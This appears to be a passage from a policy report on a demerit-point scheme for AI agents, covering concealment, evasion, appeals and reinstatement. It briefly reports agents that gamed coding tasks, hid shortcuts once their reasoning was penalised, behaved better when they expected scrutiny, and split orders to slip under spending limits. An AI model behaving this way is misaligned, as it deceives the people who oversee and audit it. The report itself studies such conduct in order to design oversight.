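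For models as for companies, a penalty that depends on disclosure can reduce disclosure without reducing the conduct. But the model did not have to weigh the chance of discovery as a company would, because training gradually favoured whatever wording scored well. The result also came from one small run. Companies can also respond to a separate penalty for concealment, whereas training a model not to hide its shortcuts might only teach it to hide them better.

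The finding matters more directly for evidence. If a developer trains its agents to avoid points and the penalty affects their written reasoning, investigators may lose one of their best clues to what went wrong. The developer should therefore base any penalty on the agent's actions. A deployer can also tell its agents that reporting a problem is an acceptable outcome, as Ozer and Nti did in their coding tasks.

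### Estimating what goes unreported

A drop in reports is poor evidence of safety. After the FAA dismissed most of its air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, it cited a decline in reported near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found that many had never reached the FAA's database. According to Moore, the FAA then raised its count of near collisions from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

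In 1985 the FAA began recording every report of a near midair collision as soon as it arrived, and pilots' reports rose to 758. Yet there were 24 actual midair collisions that year, the second-lowest total in 20 years. A rise in reports after an authority improves its reporting system may be good news, and it should not raise an agent's measured incident rate as if the agent had become worse.

The authority can estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing companies' reports with those from suppliers and outside testers. Suppose suppliers and testers report 50 genuine incidents in a year, and companies independently report 10 of them. This suggests that companies report about one incident in five, so if they reported 60 in total, the true number would be around 300. It is probably higher, because companies are more likely to report incidents that outsiders can also see.

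Random checks of logs would help find incidents that outsiders can't see. If the checks keep finding unreported incidents, the discount for reporting is too small or the penalty for concealment is too low. If companies stop reporting incidents as their totals approach the limit but suppliers keep complaining, the threat of suspension is probably leading the companies to hide incidents.

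## Preventing evasion through new names, new versions and split accounts

A company that reports every incident can still avoid suspension if it can start a new record. The furniture maker could close its deployment at nine points and register the same purchasing agent under a new name. Suppliers would then see a new agent with no points, and so would the authority unless it could connect the two records.

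Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what free new identities cost everyone else. In their model, members of a large group meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. The argument has four steps:

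1. If nobody can change names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the last round. Cheating gains a player 1 now but costs 2 in the next round, so it doesn't pay.
2. If new names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and cheat again, because the others still cooperate with newcomers.
3. The group could respond to any cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone. But a single mistake or malicious player would then end cooperation for all.
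4. The group therefore has to treat newcomers worse than established members, so that starting again costs more than cheating gains.

Friedman and Resnick call this treatment of newcomers "paying your dues". They prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes. Under this arrangement, the group loses a share α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would bring, where α is the share of members who leave and are replaced each round. The loss is about 5% if 10% leave each round and about 14% if 25% leave.

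This matters for AI agents because their deployments and model versions change so often. Many newcomers will be honest, and distrusting all of them would be wasteful. However, the players in the model have only each other to enforce the rules, while a scheme authority can also make names harder to change, which would let it treat newcomers better.

### Trucking firms that start again

American trucking firms have long been able to change names easily. Until August 2008, a firm could take on a new identity by applying online, even with its old name, address and phone number, because the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had no process for spotting such applications. After a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, that month, the agency began to vet new bus companies, and in 2009 it began to vet moving companies too. These two groups made up only 2% of new applicants in 2010.

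GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) tested a method that could screen all applicants. The method flagged a new firm if its registration details closely matched those of an earlier firm that had a reason to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating, an unsatisfactory safety rating or bankruptcy.

The method flagged 759 applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010, just under 2% of that year's applicants. Of the flagged firms, 18% were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new firms. These figures don't account for miles driven, so the flagged firms may have crashed more partly because they drove more. Still, the gap suggests that the old records contained useful warnings, which the new registrations hid.

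A match does not prove evasion, because a new firm may have bought another firm's trucks or chosen the same name by coincidence. GAO explains that FMCSA had to show that the new firm was really the old one and was trying to escape its record. A 2010 decision had left it unclear whether state or federal law set the test, so investigators gathered evidence for both. If FMCSA proved its case, it could join the two records and make the new firm pay the old one's penalties. But the fine for a first evasion was only $200 to $500, which is trivial for a firm that would otherwise have to close.

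FMCSA began testing a version of GAO's method in 2013 and extended its vetting to all new applicants in February 2016, but the problem continued. When the government launched a new registration system called Motus in May 2026, it estimated that several thousand suspicious registration numbers belonged to fraudulent firms, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). Under the old system, applicants had needed only an email address, a name and a physical address.

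Motus, the US registration system for motor carriers, checks applicants' identity documents and faces, and confirms that their businesses exist. About 800,000 existing registrants must also pass the identity check, as Cannon (2026) reports in *FMCSA readies launch of new motor carrier registration system*. The Department of Transportation declared that "the days of cycling registration numbers are over" on launch day, before there were any results. The owner of a failed firm could still ask a relative to apply, since a face scan can only show who is applying.

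Congress is considering a further measure, the SAFE Act, which is unrelated to the AI incident exchange of the same name. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers’ true colors* (2026) reports that the bill would require software that flags suspicious applications. Agency staff would make the final decisions, firms could appeal if wrongly flagged, and the software's performance would have to be audited, according to Senator Todd Young's *Young, Kim Introduce SAFE Act to Crack Down on “Chameleon Carriers”* (2026). In May a House committee added the proposal to a highway bill, which the House had not passed when Roads & Bridges published *Senate Passes Stopgap Transportation Extension, Pushing IIJA Deadline to December*.

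*DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) lists reincarnated firms among the problems the department's watchdog was targeting. Twenty cases is few compared with several thousand suspicious numbers, so the authority for AI agents should try to catch evasion at registration.

### The trade in drivers' points

Drivers can also keep their names and transfer their demerit points to someone else. A speed camera photographs the car, and the authority then asks the owner who was driving. In Australia, some owners pay a stranger to accept the blame.

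New South Wales set up a taskforce after a French national's licence collected more than 200 demerit points, according to the NSW Government's *Demerit point scheme put under the spotlight by Taskforce*. The taskforce found that one person had collected more than 1,500 points and two others more than 500 each, the NSW Government reports in *Demerit point abusers to feel the full Force of the law*. A full licence in the state has a limit of 13 points, so 1,500 points could suspend about 115 drivers. Some of the people named as drivers had never been to Australia, and the border force now helps the state check such claims.

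Police in Queensland allege that one man ran a points business for at least three years. CarExpert reports that it involved more than 200 camera notices, 695 demerit points and fines of about A$141,000.

Nobody knows how common it is for drivers to pay others to take their demerit points. In *Crackdown on bad drivers paying to keep their licence*, Gramenz reports a claim that thousands have done so, but the claim comes from someone who profited from the trade. WhichCar reports that Canberra car owners declared 42,308 times in 2025 that they had not been driving, but many of these declarations were presumably true.

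A company could similarly pay a shell firm to register as the deployer of its agent. The shell firm has no business to lose, so it could collect points until the authority suspended it, and then another would replace it. The authority should accept a company as the deployer only if that company controls the agent's permissions and pays for the model. It can check this with the model's host and the bank, much as New South Wales checks travel records.

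### When a new version clears the record

A developer can shed points without intending to. Suppose a model version gains two points a month, the limit is 12 points in a year, and a new version replaces it every two months. If each version starts at zero, none exceeds four points. The six versions collect 24 points over the year, twice the limit, but the authority suspends none of them.

Scores based on incident rates have the same weakness. With the sequential score, a version with three times the permitted incident rate needs 1.3 million tasks on average to reach the first threshold. If each release resets the score to zero, a model with that incident rate that does only a few hundred thousand tasks between releases will usually stay below the threshold.

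Carrying over all the points would bring the developer to the limit after six months. Carrying over half at each release would not solve the problem, because the total would never reach eight:

4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … < 8

The authority should instead carry points over for each fault until the developer shows it has fixed that fault. Suppose half the points come from misread prices and half from duplicate orders. After four months the developer has eight points and releases a version that reads prices correctly. The authority removes the four points for misread prices, and the model now gains only one point a month. It will reach the limit after twelve months instead of six, which gives the developer more time to fix the duplicate orders.

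To check a repair, the authority can run the new version on copies of the tasks that went wrong and on similar tasks that the developer has not seen. If the old version misread one price in 100, the new one would have to read about 300 prices in a row correctly for the authority to be 95% sure that its error rate was lower. To show that the rate had fallen to a tenth, the authority would need about 3,000 correct readings in a row. These tests are easy to run for price reading, but much harder for rare faults that appear only after days of work.

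Points for a fault should carry over to a developer's new model if it has the same fault, even if the developer trained it from scratch, because two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. But if the furniture maker switches to another developer's model, the old model's points should not carry over to the new one. Any points for the furniture maker's own settings, such as a missing spending limit, should remain on its deployment until it corrects those settings.

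Inherited points could discourage safety updates. Suppose a developer has ten points, two short of a suspension, and is considering an update that would prevent many small incidents. Almost any update can introduce a new bug, so the developer might leave the old version running. The developer might also delay an urgent security fix until the authority had tested it.

The authority can reduce this risk by letting developers release safety updates immediately and removing the old points once the tests are complete. It could also give fewer points for new bugs that a developer reports and repairs within, say, two weeks of a safety update. Developers might then describe every release as a safety update, so the authority should accept that description only when the release addresses a fault already in the register.

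### Company totals, deposits and owner checks

Adding up a developer's points across all its versions would reveal the 24 points in the example, even if each version had a new name. But a company-wide total penalises developers with many products. A developer with ten models that each gain three points a year would gain 30 points a year, although no single model was close to the limit. The authority should therefore divide the company's total by its exposure and, if the rate is high, inspect the company's testing rather than automatically suspend all its models.

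Deposits make it costly to abandon a name. A month's suspension would cost the furniture maker €10,000. Suppose a new registration costs €200 and the authority requires a person to approve all of a newcomer's orders for three months, which costs €1,500 in staff time. Changing names would then save the company €8,300. A deposit larger than that would remove the gain, if the authority kept it whenever a company abandoned an account with unresolved points.

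It is hard to set one fee or deposit for all companies because they differ in what they can afford. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an entry fee that matters 100 times as much to a group's poor members as to its rich ones. Each member gains about 10 from taking part and can gain 1 by cheating before changing names. A fee that deters the rich must be worth at least 1 to them, so it would be worth at least 100 to the poor, ten times what they gain from joining. A refundable deposit is less harsh, but a small workshop may still not have €8,300 to set aside. The authority could base each deployer's deposit on what a suspension would cost it, which would usually be less for a small deployer.

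Probation instead makes newcomers wait for full privileges. Johnson notes that an AI agent loses little socially when its identity is banned, and proposes that new agents start with minimal voting weight and no right to review others' work. Their contributions would go through a "sandbox" with closer checks until the agents had a long enough record. Johnson leaves a full analysis of attacks by groups of fake accounts to later work, so it is unclear how well probation would withstand them.

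Probation should depend on both time and tasks. If it lasted three months regardless of activity, a company could register spare accounts in advance and leave them idle until it needed one. A probation of 100,000 tasks would take the retailer's customer service agent half an hour and the wholesaler's ordering agent ten months. A sensible rule would require at least three months and a modest number of real tasks, and during that time would limit only risky actions such as large payments.

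Linking accounts by owner treats honest newcomers best, because most of them would face no extra restrictions. An authority could adapt GAO's two conditions, a match and a motive, by comparing new deployments with suspended ones. A match might be a shared bank account or emergency contact, or nearly identical instructions. The motive would be to escape a suspension or a point total close to the limit.

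Even an accurate check would flag many innocent companies. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 new deployments a year belong to companies escaping a record. A check that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 800 deployments by evaders and 980 by honest companies. A person should therefore review each match before the authority joins two records, as the SAFE Act would require for trucking firms.

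Owner checks also reduce privacy. Friedman and Resnick suggest an intermediary that verifies each person's identity and certifies only one pseudonym per person for each setting. With a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, the intermediary can certify the pseudonym without seeing it. A deployer could then hide its name from suppliers but keep the same record. The method works less well for companies than for people because an owner can set up another company. The authority would have to tie the certificate to the people who control the company, and they may use relatives or employees as fronts.

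The best default is to carry over points for each unrepaired fault and link accounts by owner, since neither burdens most honest newcomers. Deposits and probation make more sense for agents that can spend large sums or delete important data, because one undetected evader could do serious harm.

### Splitting work and staying under the limit

A company that uses a single name can still split its record across accounts. If the furniture maker's agent would earn 12 points a year, the company could run it through three accounts and earn about four points on each. Measuring rates does not fully prevent this. An account that does a million tasks a month at three times the permitted rate would reach the sequential test's first threshold after about 40 days on average. If the company divided the work among ten accounts, each would average about 13 months, and although an unlucky one would reach the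 threshold sooner, the others would keep running.

A company might also put all its risky work in one account and treat that account as disposable. The authority should pool the records of accounts that have the same owner and do similar work. When it suspends one of them, it should stop the company from moving the same task to another. It should still allow separate accounts, because companies have good reasons for them. For example, an agent that can access only one branch's data can do less damage if it goes wrong.

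Agents can also split the task itself. If the payment system rejects a €9,000 laptop order, the agent might place nine orders for €1,000 each. Each would be within the limit for a single order, so none would count as an incident. Nobody would have to tell the agent to do this, just as nobody told the agents in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks or OpenAI's tests to cheat. The authority should encourage limits on total spending as well as on single orders, for instance €1,000 per order and €3,000 per week. A weekly limit may block some legitimate purchases, so a person should be able to approve exceptions.

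A company can disguise an incident by relabelling it. The furniture maker could describe a €1,200 order as €1,000 of screws and a €200 "delivery adjustment", or call an unwanted purchase an authorised test. If the rules group incidents by cause, a company will also want to attribute ten incidents to one fault so that they count once, then claim after an update that the next incident has a different cause, so that it doesn't count as a failed repair. The authority should keep its own description of each fault and require the company to use it before and after the update. It can check a random sample of labels against invoices and suppliers' complaints, although this takes staff time that it could spend on serious incidents.

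A company that stays under the limit by repairing its agent after reaching ten points is doing what the scheme intends, like the Quebec drivers who took more care when they were close to a ban. It is evading the scheme if it instead moves the agent's work to another account until the old points expire. Keeping the limit secret would make evasion harder, but honest companies would no longer know how close they were to it. Random inspections, restrictions that begin well below the limit and points that expire gradually would make staying at 11 points less valuable.

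Each form of evasion leaves different signs in the data, but most of these signs can also have an innocent explanation:

| Form of evasion | Sign in the data | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New name | A deployment with the same suppliers and instructions appears soon after a suspension | A consultant uses one template for many clients |
| Paid nominee | One deployer collects points from agents in unrelated businesses | It runs agents for other companies |
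| New version | Old incidents recur when the authority repeats the tasks on the new version | The developer tried to fix the fault and failed |
| Split accounts | The pooled incident rate is too high, but no single account reaches the threshold | Each branch has its own account for security |
| Split orders | Many orders fall just below the limit and go to the same supplier on the same day | The supplier bills each delivery separately |
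| Relabelling | Incidents move into categories without points, but refunds and complaints don't fall | Staff have corrected earlier labelling mistakes |
| Staying under the limit | Incidents stop at 10 or 11 points while the same work grows in another account | The company is replacing the agent |

The authority could estimate how much evasion its checks miss by investigating the owners of a random sample of new deployments by hand. If 20 out of 1,000 were escaping an old record and the automatic check had flagged only 12 of them, the check would be missing about 40% of evaders. The estimate would be rough with so few cases, but repeating the exercise every year would show whether evaders were learning to avoid the check.

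## Handling appeals and reinstatement

An authority that handles thousands of incidents will sometimes suspend an agent by mistake. It must also decide when a rightly suspended agent may work again. American pilots' appeals are a good model for correcting mistakes, because a pilot who loses a certificate often loses an income too, while one who wrongly keeps a certificate may endanger passengers.

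### How pilots appeal

Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must tell a pilot the charges before it suspends or revokes a certificate and, except in an emergency, must give the pilot a chance to answer them. At this informal stage, the pilot can send documents or meet an FAA lawyer, and the FAA may then drop the case or reduce the sanction.

If the FAA issues an order anyway, the pilot has 20 days to appeal to the NTSB and can do so by letter. Procedural rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations require the FAA to prove its case. According to the NTSB's *Description of the Airman Appeals Process*, one of the agency's judges hears the case, and the losing side can appeal to the full Board and then to a federal court.

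The pilot can also ask for the FAA's investigation report, though the FAA may remove some material, such as the identity of a confidential source. If the FAA fails to provide the report without good cause, the judge can dismiss the case. If either side ignores a timely request to preserve evidence, the judge may assume the evidence would have counted against that side.

If the FAA waits more than six months after an alleged offence to tell the pilot about it, the pilot can ask the judge to dismiss the charge as stale. The FAA must then show that it had good cause for the delay or that the public interest requires a sanction. AviationPros' *Staying Legal* (2010) explains that a late charge makes witnesses and evidence hard to find, but adds that this defence seldom succeeds.

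The stale-complaint rule also has a large exception for charges that the pilot is unqualified to hold a certificate. The FAA typically brings such charges as emergencies, according to *Acting unethically?*, an article by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. AOPA isn't neutral, because it represents the people the FAA sanctions, but the exception does give an agency that has been slow an incentive to make a more serious accusation to avoid the time limit.

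An authority for AI agents would need a much shorter notification deadline than six months, because the instance may be gone within minutes and the model version within weeks. It could have 30 days from receiving a report to notify the company. Counting the 30 days from the incident would reward companies that hide incidents for a month.

### Emergency orders

An appeal normally postpones the FAA's order until the case ends. Without this rule, a pilot could serve a whole 30-day suspension before anyone reviewed the charges. In an emergency, the order takes effect at once and the pilot must surrender the certificate, but the review is much faster.

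| | Ordinary order | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Time to appeal | 20 days | 10 days |
| Can the pilot fly during the appeal? | Yes | No |
| Challenge to the claimed urgency | Not needed | Within 2 days, with a ruling 5 days later |
| Hearing | At least 30 days' notice | Within 30 days of the appeal |
| Time to appeal the judge's decision | 10 days | 2 days |
| Final decision by the Board | No fixed deadline | Within 60 days of the first appeal |

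Pilots who need more time to prepare can give up the fast timetable, as the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* explains, but they stay grounded in the meantime.

A judge deciding whether the FAA was right to call a case an emergency assumes the FAA's factual allegations are true. The pilot can submit evidence that delaying the sanction would be safe, but can't win at this stage just by denying the charges. This is hard on an innocent pilot, and the NTSB noted in the Federal Register (2003) that general administrative law does not provide for sanctions before a hearing has established the charges. However, nobody could settle disputed facts in five days, and the full hearing follows within weeks.

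Few pilots dispute that their case is an emergency, and judges rarely agree with those who do. The NTSB received 284 cases in 2025, 68 of them emergencies, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Judges granted one of the nine petitions that disputed the emergency. They scheduled 75 hearings but held only 16, so most of the 295 cases they closed that year ended in some other way, such as a settlement or a withdrawal. These figures don't show how often pilots win.

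The best available count of outcomes, in AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002*, is old. It covers 79 decisions by the full Board, of which the FAA won 63 and the other side won 15. The count doesn't show that the Board favours the FAA, because pilots lose more hearings than the FAA does and so file more of the appeals, many of which are weak.

The Board also has limited power over the sanction. AOPA's *For the record FAA vs NTSB* reports that a federal appeals court told the Board to defer to the FAA's choice of sanction unless that choice has no basis in law or fact. For AI agents, the appeal body should be able to replace a suspension with a restriction, because the parties will often agree that an incident happened and disagree only about how much of the agent's work to stop.

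A fast review also depends on having judges at work. When government funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, the NTSB furloughed all its administrative law judges and stopped even emergency hearings, so pilots under emergency orders had to wait, according to the NTSB's *Notice of Unavailability* (2025). American railway law guards against such delays. Under *49 USC 20104*, an emergency order lapses if a requested review is unfinished after 30 days, unless the Secretary of Transportation decides in writing that the emergency continues. Emergency stops for AI agents should have the same limit once an official has extended them beyond the first 48 hours.

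### Appeals against online platforms

Online platforms handle far more appeals than the NTSB. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users two ways to challenge a decision about their posts or accounts. Under Article 20, they can complain to the platform. The platform may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, as a question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) points out. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, without going to court.

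*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the Act's first two years, and that the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30%. Outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, but they handled only a tiny fraction as many cases.

These rates show that platforms make many mistakes, but not how often they make them, because people are more likely to appeal if they think the decision was wrong. Suppose an authority suspends 1,000 agents, 50 of them wrongly. If companies appeal 40 of the wrongful suspensions and 60 of the others, and the appeal body decides every case correctly, it will reverse 40% of the decisions it reviews, even though the authority's error rate is 5%. To estimate that error rate, the authority would have to review a random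 sample of all its suspensions, including those that nobody appealed.

Missing evidence can distort the figures even more. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, decided more than 10,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. It could see the disputed content in nearly 3,000 of them and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those, RTÉ reports. In the other 7,000 or so, the platform sent nothing and the user won by default. Overall, users won roughly 88% of their cases, but four in five of those wins were defaults, which don't show whether the platform had been right. Another body, User Rights, found 84.4% of the platform decisions it examined unjustified, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

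Appeals Centre Europe has the most trouble getting evidence from platforms in disputes over account suspensions, the closest equivalent to suspending an agent. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms had supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 (under 3%). The centre says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide it. Its decisions don't bind platforms either, so a user who wins by default may still not get their account back. An appeal body for AI agents therefore needs the power to compel evidence and enforce a remedy.

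### Who could appeal for an agent

The pilot who loses the certificate is the obvious person to appeal. Suspending an agent affects more people, and they have different objections.

| Who appeals | What they could contest | What they would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer with points | Whether the incident happened, its cause and the sanction | The incident log, the supplier's evidence and the agent's registered permissions |
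| Developer with points | Whether the fault lies in the model version | Logs from several deployments, with customers' data removed |
| Deployer without incidents whose model version the authority suspends | Whether the suspension should cover its own use | A description of the fault and of the tasks that trigger it |
| Person who depends on the agent | How and when the agent stops, and what replaces it | The date of the suspension and the backup plan |
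| Supplier whose report the authority rejected | The rejection | The authority's reasons |

The developer should be the one to dispute whether a model version is faulty, with one decision applying to everyone, because thousands of deployers could not each reopen the question. But other people affected by a suspension should be able to request an exception. A deployer that uses the model only to sort emails could argue that a fault in reading prices doesn't affect it, and a patient whose hospital uses the agent to arrange appointments could object that nobody has taken over the work. An official could decide these requests quickly without investigating the incident again.

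The supplier in the last row also needs a remedy, because officials can wrongly reject a report as well as wrongly give points. European users can challenge a platform's decision to leave harmful content online, as they can a decision to remove content. If only companies with points could appeal, officials could avoid appeals by rejecting difficult reports.

Some of the evidence will be confidential. The developer may not want a deployer to see its monitoring methods, and a supplier may fear retaliation from a large customer. The NTSB's rules on the FAA's investigation reports suggest a workable default, which is to disclose everything except defined categories. The appeal body could read the withheld parts itself. Companies would also have to keep suitable records. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), a study of who should control agents that work inside users' accounts, lists records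 of what the user had authorised, what the agent accessed and when, which actions the user confirmed, and how other systems responded.

If the authority can't produce its evidence, it should cancel the company's demerit points, just as a user wins by default against a platform that can't produce its evidence. In one case that AOPA describes, a judge dismissed the charges against a pilot because the FAA had not told the pilot about its investigation. Dismissal protects people from unfair treatment, but an agent may still be dangerous afterward because its software hasn't been repaired. An authority that makes such a mistake should cancel the points and keep only the restriction on the faulty function until somebody has tested it.

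### How fast a decision must come

Pilots may wait 60 days for a final decision on an emergency appeal. Being suspended for that long would cost the furniture maker €20,000, at €10,000 a month. If the suspension was only for a month, it would end before the decision, and winning would be of little use. But if every appeal postponed the sanction for 60 days, the retailer's customer service agent would cause another 600 incidents and the wholesaler's ordering agent another four.

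The authority should therefore postpone the sanction when the likely harm during the appeal is small, and otherwise keep only the part that prevents that harm. For example, the furniture maker could keep using its agent while a person approves orders above €500. When the authority has to stop an agent completely, it could follow the NTSB's timetable, with a ruling on the urgency within a week and a hearing within a month.

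Companies might appeal just to gain time, much as Quebec drivers close to a ban benefited when convictions were slow. If an appeal fails, the authority should count the points from the date of the incident, along with every other point that was still valid on that date, so that the delay doesn't help the company shed older points. An agent can also easily write hundreds of appeals, so each company should get one appeal per incident unless it finds new evidence.

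### Suspensions that serve a business interest

A platform that runs its own points scheme may have reasons other than safety for suspending an agent. If the furniture maker's agent buys through an online marketplace that also sells its own purchasing agent, the marketplace could suspend this competitor and cite "abnormal load" on its servers.

Zhang and Xu study this conflict with an economic model of a user, an agent's maker and a platform. If the platform can exclude any agent at will, the user and the maker invest too little in making the agent work well, because the platform can shut it out after they have spent the money. If users have an unconditional right to use agents, the maker invests too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu propose protecting an agent's access once it meets a published standard and letting the platform refuse agents that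 don't.

Zhang and Xu would require any refusal to rest on evidence, match the risk, treat competitors equally and be open to review. Emergency suspensions would have a time limit and require logged technical reasons. If the parties dispute the risk or can fix it, the agent's maker would get notice, a chance to repair the fault, an appeal and a new certification. They don't claim that their model proves these particular rules are best, and their simulations are only illustrations.

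The safeguards would still make a false excuse harder to defend. The marketplace would have to show how many requests the furniture maker's agent sent, what the published limit was, and whether it had suspended other agents, including its own, for sending the same number. A platform could write a limit that only its competitors exceed, so someone also has to review the limits. Zhang and Xu discuss three possible certifiers: platforms, which know their own systems best but have a conflict of interest; governments, which may be too slow; and independent auditors under public oversight, which avoid much of both problems. They find auditors more attractive when the platform competes with the agents it judges. An appeal body should be independent for the same reason, as the NTSB is separate from the FAA.

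### Waiting or proving a repair

A purchasing agent that misreads prices will still misread them after a six-month suspension unless somebody changes it. Most driving bans end on a set date, which is defensible because drivers may have learned something from losing their licence or from a rehabilitation course. The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer comparison for agents, since it returned to service after twenty months on the ground because its software and pilot training had changed.

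Reinstatement should depend on evidence of a repair, and the company should have to supply it, even though the authority had to prove the original incident. The burden of proof shifts in a similar way for pilots. The FAA must prove its case to revoke a certificate, but a pilot who later applies for a new one and appeals a refusal must prove that the refusal was wrong.

A company's word is not enough, as Waymo's failed school bus fix showed. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a proposal for supervising robots and other autonomous systems after certification, set out a more demanding route:

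1. In "shadow mode", the system plans its actions, but a person confirms everything of consequence before it happens.
2. In a supervised trial, the system works under full human oversight for a set time and on a set range of tasks.
3. An audit checks the system's record, the root cause of the incident and the repair. Only then does the system get its permission back.
4. If the authority had revoked the permission, the system must also pass the full certification again under current conditions.

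The furniture maker's agent would first draft orders for an employee to approve. It would then place small orders itself while the employee checked each one. Finally, an auditor would test whether the payment system still accepted an order above €1,000.

Eide and Holt also require the new certification to test for the fault that made it necessary. Otherwise the company could pass with a fresh set of tasks that never trigger the fault. They would let the system's permissions shrink automatically but require a person to approve any expansion, because a mistaken restriction is easy to undo, while the harm from a mistaken expansion may not be. Approval could be slow if the authority has too few reviewers. The authority should decide on a complete application within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and give reasons for a refusal.

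Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not tested the *ARC-2* design on real or simulated systems, and they don't say how long each stage should last. Some models in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks behaved better when they expected scrutiny, so results from the supervised stages may overstate how well an agent will behave in normal use. The agent should therefore have the same instructions during the trial as it normally does, with no mention of the supervision.

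### Why suspensions should be reversible

Eide and Holt argue that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent will try to avoid detection instead of correcting the fault. The rule for when it pays to report an incident supports this. Suppose the furniture maker expects to use its agent for two more years, and losing it costs €10,000 a month. If reporting one more incident meant losing the agent permanently, reporting would cost the company €240,000. With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty for hiding the incident would have to exceed €1.2 million to make reporting worthwhile, compared with €50,000 for a one-month suspension.

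The argument doesn't rule out severe sanctions, because a permanent ban might also make companies more careful before anything goes wrong. It applies best to faults that a company can find and repair. Revocation makes more sense when a company has deliberately hidden evidence, because the authority can't trust the tests and logs the company would submit to get its agent back.

### How many clean tasks are enough

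If an agent has a true incident rate of *r* per task, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without an incident is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that the rate is below some limit, the authority needs enough clean tasks that an agent at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of completing them:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes *n* tasks with no incidents, the upper limit on its incident rate is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below two incidents per million tasks, it needs 3 / 0.000002 = 1.5 million tasks without an incident.

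The retailer's customer service agent does that many in about seven hours, but the wholesaler's ordering agent would need twelve and a half years. Even the retailer could not have a person confirm every task, because 1.5 million confirmations at one minute each would take 25,000 hours. For busy agents, people should confirm only the risky actions, such as large refunds.

Requiring a perfect record would also fail many agents whose incident rate is well below the permitted one. An agent with half the permitted rate would complete 1.5 million tasks without an incident only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would do so 74% of the time. The authority could instead allow up to two incidents in 3.15 million tasks, which gives the same 95% confidence. The agent with a tenth of the permitted rate would then pass 97% of the time.

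The wholesaler can prove the more modest claim that its agent's incident rate has fallen. The agent used to cause 200 incidents per million tasks, so 15,000 tasks without an incident, or about six weeks of work, would be enough. The agent could complete that many much sooner if it ran on copies of old orders. The authority could then restore the agent with a low spending limit and raise the limit as evidence accumulated.

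Clean tasks count toward reinstatement only if the fault could have occurred in them. For example, Waymo's cars could drive a million miles in the school holidays without meeting a stopped school bus. The authority should therefore keep a separate count, apart from the total, of the kinds of tasks that used to trigger the fault.

### Pony.ai's return in California

The self-driving company Pony.ai waited about a year to get its California permit back, although it had immediately corrected the rounding error behind its 2021 crash. NHTSA accepted the correction and saw no need to take the three affected cars off the road permanently, according to the California State Assembly. California was more cautious and required a safety driver.

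This condition resembles the supervised stages in *ARC-2*. It was reasonable because correcting one line of code doesn't show that the rest of the software is sound. California suspended Pony.ai a second time over its safety drivers, apparently because it had let people with driving violations test its cars. The Assembly's account is unclear about the order of events, but the two suspensions called for different evidence. A software test could show that the rounding error was gone, but confirming that the company now checked its drivers would require inspecting the company itself.

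Pony.ai has since left California and operates in China. It may have left for other reasons, so its departure doesn't prove that the process was too slow. Still, a company with a clear list of tests to pass can at least estimate when it will be reinstated.

California's April 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles require data on the repair before the DMV lifts a restriction, but the Assembly's summary doesn't specify a required number of incident-free miles. Companies must also report total miles, system failures and every time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, so the DMV can calculate how often these problems occur per mile before and after a repair.

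The same rules do set minimum distances for new permits. An ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can drive alone. Even with no crashes in that distance, its true crash rate could still be as high as one per 17,000 miles by the 3/*n* rule, which would be terrible for a human driver. The minimum can therefore exclude a very bad system but can't show that a system is safe.

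### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot that was producing sexualised images of people without their consent. Both restored access within about three weeks, after the chatbot's owner promised or introduced new safeguards. Indonesia restored access conditionally and warned that it could block Grok again.

The short block put pressure on the company without cutting users off for long. But neither government appears to have published a test showing how often the new safeguards failed. Officials could easily have tried 300 requests of the kind that had worked before, and if Grok had refused them all, its failure rate on such requests would probably have been below 1%. Even that might not have been good enough, because with a million attempts a day, a 1% failure rate would still produce 10,000 images, and determined users would look for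 wordings that the officials hadn't tried. The governments would therefore have needed to keep testing after Grok returned.

An authority can check how well its appeals and reinstatements work by looking for patterns in the results. If companies often win appeals only after their suspension has ended, decisions are coming too late. If most reversals result from missing logs, the authority is acting without evidence or failing to preserve it. If agents repeat the same fault soon after reinstatement, the reinstatement tests are too easy. If few companies apply for reinstatement, they may have found it easier to start again under a new name.
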